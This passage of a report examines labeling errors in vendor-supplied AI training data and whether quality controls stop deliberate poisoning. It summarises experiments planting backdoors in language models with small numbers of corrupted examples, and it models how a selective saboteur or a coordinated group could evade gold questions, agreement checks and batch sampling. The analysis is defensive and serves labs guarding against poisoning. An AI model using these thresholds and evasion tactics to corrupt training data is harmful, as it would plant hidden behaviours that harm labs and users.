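- *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the labels and counting those the model disagreed with. Reversing them improved a chatbot trained on the data, which suggests that more of the reversals were right than wrong.
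- Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each pair with a similar pair whose label seemed to contradict it, and decide which label was at fault.

| Check of HH-RLHF | Sample | Share at fault |
|---|---|---|
| *Wait, that's not an option* | 50 filtered examples | Over 40 percent |
| *RLTHF* | The full dataset | 25 percent |
| Song and colleagues | 1,490 random pairs | 14.9 percent |

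These figures differ so much partly because each check counted something different. A preferred answer can contain a mistake and still be better than the alternative, so the 40 percent figure doesn't mean taskers chose wrongly that often. The 14.9 percent figure depends on Gemini's judgment. When Song and colleagues gave pairs from the dataset's test portion to models from three companies, all three agreed on only 48 percent of them.

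Two other datasets are closer to what labs buy, because vendors helped make them. Nvidia hired the annotators for HelpSteer2, a set of graded chatbot answers, through Scale AI. Song and colleagues paired answers that had top marks with similar answers that had low marks, then used Gemini to check whether both had the same flaw. This check confirmed a contradiction in four of 70 randomly chosen pairs (5.7 percent) and in 18 of 70 pairs that their software had flagged as suspicious. Neither figure is an error rate for the whole dataset, since most top-rated answers had no similar low-rated answer to compare with.

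OpenAI made GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with help from freelancers and Surge AI. It had contractors solve some of the finished problems again and estimated that 1.7 percent had serious errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave a sample of the problems to several models and inspected every problem that at least one model got wrong. They found faults in about 5 percent of the sample. Their method misses a bad problem if every model's answer matches the answer key, so the true rate could be higher.

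The closest example of a back-check on preference ratings is in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024). Trained internal annotators and outside annotators rated the same 209 pairs of answers. They gave the same verdict on 70 percent and opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. On the rest, only one group saw a tie. Counting every mismatch as an error would have given an error rate more than six times as high as counting only opposite verdicts.

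Software alone can miss most labeling errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited the labels on scanned documents. Automated detection produced an estimated error rate of 2 to 6 percent, but human reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 percent of the pages. The software had caught fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels.

### Audits by rivals and by labs

It matters who publishes an audit, because the publisher may benefit from the findings. Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for testing models. Datacurve, a competing vendor, reviewed some of the benchmark's automatic grading while promoting its own test, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed.

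Datacurve had an obvious reason to use a harsh standard, and the standard can change the result. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI tools that write doctors' notes, flagged between 28 and 97 percent of the same notes depending on the standard. A lab reading a competitor's audit should ask how the auditor defined a fault and chose the sample. It should also ask for the items and recheck some of them.

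Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro also found serious problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* covers the whole set and judges 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The benchmark's maintainers did not reply to a report of this finding. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34 percent of the full set. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks. These results support Datacurve's general complaint but not its exact figure, which counts verdicts on attempts rather than broken tasks.

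OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding faults in an older test, SWE-bench Verified, so its audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed that its own advice had been wrong. Epoch AI had estimated the older test's error rate at 5 to 10 percent, partly because three people had checked each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reported faults in 59.4 percent of 138 hard tasks. Those tasks weren't a random sample, but the faulty ones, about 82, make up 16 percent of the test's 500 tasks, which is above Epoch AI's estimate.

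All of these were audits of public tests. No frontier lab appears to have published an audit of training data it bought from a vendor, or said how often it commissions one. Contracts are private, so labs may be commissioning these audits without announcing them.

Model developers also test the data themselves, according to reports from China. 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 (2026) write in *AI 数据公司凶猛* that developers now run test training with and without purchased data, and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be very poor. Z Finance also reports vendor-by-vendor tests and permanent bans. These tests can show a lab that a vendor's data doesn't help its model, but not who made the data or what the vendor knew about it.

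## Whether controls against careless work also stop deliberate poisoning

The checks described so far mainly target people who deliver bad data to save time or money. Someone who poisons data instead places harmful items in training data to change how the trained model behaves, and may work more carefully than anyone else on the project.

### The contractor who picked the worst answers

One of the contractors Cox interviewed in September 2026 had worked on models for various AI companies. They said they wanted to sabotage the training, so they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately chose the worst one.

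The random choices are ordinary spam, whatever the motive. The deliberate ones are sabotage, but crude, because the contractor described no particular behaviour they wanted a model to learn.

Gold questions would catch a tasker who deliberately picked the worse answer every time. If a careful tasker gets 95 percent of gold questions right, this one would get 5 percent, which is even easier to spot than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A tasker who sabotages only some items is harder to identify. Someone who picks the worse answer on a fifth of the items and answers the rest carefully would score 77 percent, the same as someone who guesses on two-fifths of them. The vendor can't tell from the score whether a tasker is sabotaging or guessing, but it has good reason to remove them either way.

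The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. If 300 people share the work equally and one always picks the worse answer, a third of 1 percent of the labels are wrong. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) supports the contractor's doubts. In its experiments with direct preference optimization, general damage required corrupting about 25 percent of the data, even when the researchers selected which items to corrupt. Corrupting 25 percent of the labels would take 75 of the 300 raters.

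But in the same experiments, poisoning only 0.5 percent of the data was enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Two of the 300 raters could supply that much, so a saboteur with a specific goal is a greater threat to a lab than a disgruntled one.

### The gaps that let in both

The best argument that anti-spam controls also hinder saboteurs is that spammers and saboteurs get in the same way. By the former workers' account, which Landymore relays, a saboteur could have joined Scale's project for Google, and returned after a ban, as easily as spammers did. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks, makes the more general point that developers often depend on crowdsourced examples, which are hard to vet, so attackers can mix in harmful ones.

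Spam also makes sabotage harder to notice. If reviewers reject 2,000 items a day for gibberish and pasted chatbot text, they will probably assume that one strange answer came from a lazy worker. If they rejected only 20, they would have time to ask why someone wrote it.

Good records also help against both careless work and deliberate poisoning, because a vendor that can pull everything a cheat submitted can do the same for a saboteur. Basic security helps against both as well. Outsiders could edit some of Scale's project documents, and if those had included a rating guide, a hostile outsider could have misled hundreds of honest taskers without being hired.

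Controls that catch careless work may miss deliberate poisoning. A spammer saves time by cutting corners on most items, so checking even a small sample is likely to find some of them. A saboteur can corrupt only a few items and do honest work on the rest, including any that look like tests. How worrying this is depends on how few corrupted items are enough to poison a model.

### How much corrupted data was enough in experiments

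The best-known result is about pretraining, the initial training on existing text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With 250 corrupted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

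Vendors mostly sell data for later stages of training, so the team's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant here. Fine-tuning trains a model on examples like the demonstrations that taskers write. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, trying to plant a backdoor that would make it switch from English to German after a trigger. With all three sets, the backdoor worked more than 80 percent of the time once between 50 and 90 examples were corrupt. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Again, success depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples and hardly on their share of the data.

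Each of the 100 chemists who wrote the earlier batch of 10,000 chemistry problems contributed 100, so one person could supply that many poisoned examples. But the number needed to pass 80 percent ranged from 20 to 90 when the researchers changed how strongly GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from each example.

These counts don't apply to preference comparisons, for which researchers usually report the share of corrupted data. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested poisoning on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. Corrupting 0.5 percent of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the trigger from 73 to 43 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74 percent, so a normal accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

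Getting the backdoor into the chatbot itself was much harder. This required corrupting about 5 percent of the training data, or more than 2,000 conversations, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical. They also found a sign that the share of corrupted data matters more than the count for this kind of data. Training twice on data with 3 percent corruption produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5 percent, even though the chatbot saw more corrupted prompts in total.

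Newer experiments use direct preference optimization instead of a reward model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to make 22 models mention a chosen brand or political topic after a trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test on two models with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters.

| Experiment | Preference data corrupted | Result |
|---|---|---|
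| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5 percent | The reward model favoured harmful answers on most triggered prompts |
| Rando and Tramèr | 5 percent | The chatbot gave harmful answers after the trigger |
| *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* | 0.5 percent | The chatbot acquired a backdoor |
| Fu and colleagues | 3 percent | Average mentions after the trigger rose by between 1 and 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
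| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10 percent | The models learned the corrupted preference almost perfectly, but it carried over only partly to their own answers |

Fu and colleagues' results varied so much between models that it is risky to generalize from one. A model with 9 billion parameters was almost unaffected, while one with 14 billion was the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, most models behaved within two percentage points of normal.

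Fu and colleagues also rewrote the preferred answers, which an annotator who only picks between two answers can't do. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic malicious annotator can change only which answer is marked as preferred. A tasker who writes demonstrations has much more power because they control the whole text. On this evidence, a lab should guard its demonstration orders more closely than its preference orders, even though a demonstration is easier to read and check.

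### What later training removes

A backdoor has to last through the rest of the lab's training, and many don't. When Souly and colleagues put all the corrupted examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with enough clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour weakened the backdoor considerably.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that carry out tasks. When 0.01 or 0.0005 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after all the later training. The 0.0005 percent rate is within the range of shares that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' models. When 0.1 percent was poisoned, the trigger still worked on 20 percent of prompts at least once in 32 attempts. Each result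 comes from a single run, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

Clean training can also hide a backdoor without removing it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrupted 90 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples, and the backdoor's trigger then worked more than 90 percent of the time. Clean preference training reduced that rate to nearly zero. A lab that tested the model at that point would probably conclude that its fine-tuning examples were fine.

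When the researchers corrupted both stages of training on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 22 corrupted demonstrations and 1 percent of the preference pairs were enough to produce a backdoor that worked every time. With clean preference data, even 180 corrupted demonstrations had no effect. When they used a reward model instead, corrupting either stage alone had little effect, but corrupting both worked on the larger models.

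In these tests, the corrupted data at both stages used the same trigger, as it might if one group had planned the whole attack. When two attackers used different triggers, each trigger had a separate effect and the later one dominated, so attackers who don't coordinate may not help each other much.

A lab could make a planned attack harder by buying demonstrations and preference comparisons from different vendors, though the same person can sign up with both. The lab could also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs no preference labels, but then a saboteur could supply wrong answer keys.

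### Finding 25 items in 10,000

Suppose 25 items in a batch of 10,000 are poisoned, and the lab reads a random sample. If N is the size of the batch, k the number of poisoned items and n the number the lab reads, the chance that the sample contains at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If the lab reads 200 items, the chance is about 40 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the lab would have to read about 1,130 items. At the earlier rate of $65 an hour and 20 minutes an item, that would cost about $24,500 instead of $4,300.

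Even then, the inspector has to recognize the poisoned item. If the inspector recognizes a share s of poisoned items, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − sn/N)ᵏ. The table gives the chance of finding at least one poisoned item.

| Items read | Inspector recognizes every poisoned item | Recognizes half | Recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 percent | 22 percent | 5 percent |
| 1,130 | 95 percent | 77 percent | 25 percent |
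| 10,000 | 100 percent | Almost 100 percent | 93 percent |

The last column may be the most realistic. A wrong choice in a preference comparison can look like a difference in taste. Searching safety data for dangerous content doesn't help much either, because labs expect that data to contain harmful prompts, as Rando and Tramèr point out. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that automated quality filters remove many openly harmful items but keep some harmless-looking ones that still make a model less safe.

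Finding a poisoned item doesn't necessarily lead the lab to reject the batch. Under the earlier acceptance plan, the lab accepts a batch if a sample of 200 items has no more than seven defects. If a batch had 25 poisoned items, its sample would contain half a poisoned item on average, so the batch would almost certainly pass if the rest of the work was good.

The lab therefore needs a separate rule for items that look deliberately poisoned. When it finds one, it should read everything else the same person submitted. If one chemist wrote all 25 poisoned items and 75 good ones, the lab would have to read only 99 more items to reach the other 24. The rule would not help if 25 people had each written one, because the rest of their work would be clean.

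### How each control performs

| Control | Random error | One selective saboteur | Several acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Strong | Weak | Weak, and they can share the questions |
| Agreement | Strong | Strong if three people rate each item; useless if one does | Fails when they outnumber honest raters |
| Review | Good for visible faults | Weak if the item looks normal | Fails if the reviewer is one of them |
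| Batch sampling | Strong | Weak when poisoned items are rare | Weak, and harder to trace |
| Identity checks | Little effect | Make it harder to return after a ban | Make extra accounts more expensive |
| Limits on each person's share | Contain the damage | Useful if the limit is low enough | Weaker with every extra account |

Gold questions measure effort. In one version of Liu and colleagues' model, a tasker's commitment runs from 0, for random choices, to 1, for choices that fully reflect the quality of the answers. Someone who deliberately prefers worse answers would be at −1, outside that range. No single number describes a selective saboteur, who is at 1 for most items and −1 for a few.

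Suppose such a person corrupts 25 of their 1,000 comparisons. If 20 gold questions are representative of that work, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one is of the kind they corrupt. But a careful tasker also gets one gold question in 20 wrong, so one mistake is weak evidence of sabotage. If the saboteur targets a single subject that no gold question covers, the gold questions will not detect it. The lab should write extra gold questions for subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

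Checking agreement between workers exposes spammers well because their answers are unrelated to the correct ones. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes software that uses this pattern to identify them. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added artificial spammers to real datasets until half of all labels were malicious, and methods that estimate each worker's ability remained consistently robust.

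If three people rate every item and the lab takes the majority, one saboteur cannot outvote two honest raters who agree. But three ratings triple the cost, and many datasets have only one rating per item. In HH-RLHF, for example, the same person wrote the prompt and rated the answers in each conversation.

Several saboteurs can win a vote if the vendor happens to assign them the same item. If five of 100 taskers are saboteurs and the vendor assigns items at random, about 59 of every 10,000 items would go to at least two saboteurs. With five saboteurs among 1,000 taskers, fewer than one in 10,000 would. Random assignment to a large pool is therefore a good defence, but it doesn't work if taskers choose their own items, because saboteurs can then choose the same ones.

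**Review** only catches faults the reviewer can see. A reviewer who checks whether an answer is clear, complete and within the guidelines may have no reason to reject a poisoned one. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write each prompt and another rate the answers, which is a cheap way to make sabotage harder. With 100 taskers and random assignment, only about 1 percent of a saboteur's prompts would reach a particular accomplice.

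A hostile reviewer is more dangerous than a hostile tasker because reviewers handle more items. At the earlier quota of 12 an hour, a reviewer would pass or reject 480 items in a 40-hour week. Vendors should therefore check reviewers more thoroughly than taskers, and sometimes have a second reviewer examine work that the first has passed.

**Batch sampling** works better when the lab samples by tasker, as described earlier, mostly because problems are then easier to trace. Suppose the lab reads five items from each of 100 taskers and investigates anyone with at least two defects. If one person wrote all 25 poisoned items, among 100 of their own, the lab has a 77 percent chance of reading at least one and a 37 percent chance of investigating that person. If 25 people wrote one each, the lab still has a 72 percent chance of reading at least one, but one poisoned item per person is too few to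 trigger an investigation.

Identity checks don't stop a qualified person from making mistakes or committing sabotage under their own name. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign whose members reportedly work for major American AI companies, and people like that could pass any credential check. The checks are more useful against someone who returns after a ban, or a group that wants more accounts than it has members, though the group could still rent accounts.

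**Limits on each person's share** need to reflect the kind of data. For fine-tuning, the experiments suggest limiting the number of items each person contributes, because a percentage limit allows more items as the dataset grows. One percent of 10,000 demonstrations is 100, already more than the 50 to 90 corrupted examples that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one percent of 100,000 is 1,000. But a limit of 20 items per person would require 500 writers for an order of 10,000, and few vendors could recruit that many without lowering their standards.

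If each annotator could label at most 1 percent of the preference data, a saboteur would need at least four accomplices for an attack that requires 5 percent of the labels, as Rando and Tramèr's did. The limit wouldn't stop an attack that requires 0.5 percent. It would still reduce the harm from careless work, because no single spammer could spoil much of the batch.

### Why penalties affect the vendor more than the saboteur

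Bonuses, delayed payment and rejected batches work because taskers and vendors want to be paid. A saboteur may not care about losing a week's wages, and a careful one may earn every bonus. Better pay would help only with people like Cox's contractor, and only if resentment of the job was part of their motive.

The vendor has the same incentives with poisoning as with spam. Suppose a reviewer finds that a tasker corrupted 25 items in a batch the lab has already accepted. By the earlier calculation, staying silent costs the vendor less on average than owning up if the chance of discovery is below about 11 percent.

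If the lab reads 200 items and its inspectors recognize one poisoned item in ten, the chance of discovery is 5 percent. Because the lab is less likely to find poisoning than spam, the vendor has more reason to hide it. If the lab promised never to drop a vendor for promptly reporting sabotage, reporting would again be the better choice for the vendor. The lab may find this promise hard to make after an attack, so it should put it in the contract beforehand.

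Cox's contractor chose answers at random partly as sabotage, and from the outside those choices would look like those of anyone else who answered at random. So even when removing someone for random answers seems like enough, the vendor should also check whether the wrong answers concentrate on one subject, and give the lab the codes of all the items that person rated.

### Whether this has happened through a vendor

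No one is publicly known to have poisoned a frontier lab's model through a data vendor. Cox's contractor is the closest example, but nothing connects that person's choices to a fault in any model. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than the feasibility of poisoning public web pages.

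Some people want to damage AI models. The Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data from the web. The campaign doesn't involve vendors, but a supporter who also worked as a tasker would have a more direct way to corrupt training data.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A backdoor may go unnoticed unless someone uses the trigger, and a lab that found one might not announce it. However, poisoning a model would be harder for a tasker than it was for the researchers. The researchers knew which data would go into training, at what stage and in what proportion, and they could test the result and try again. A tasker often doesn't know which lab the work is for, whether the lab will use it, or what training will follow. This secrecy keeps honest taskers from warning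 a lab about junk data, but it also makes an attack harder to plan.
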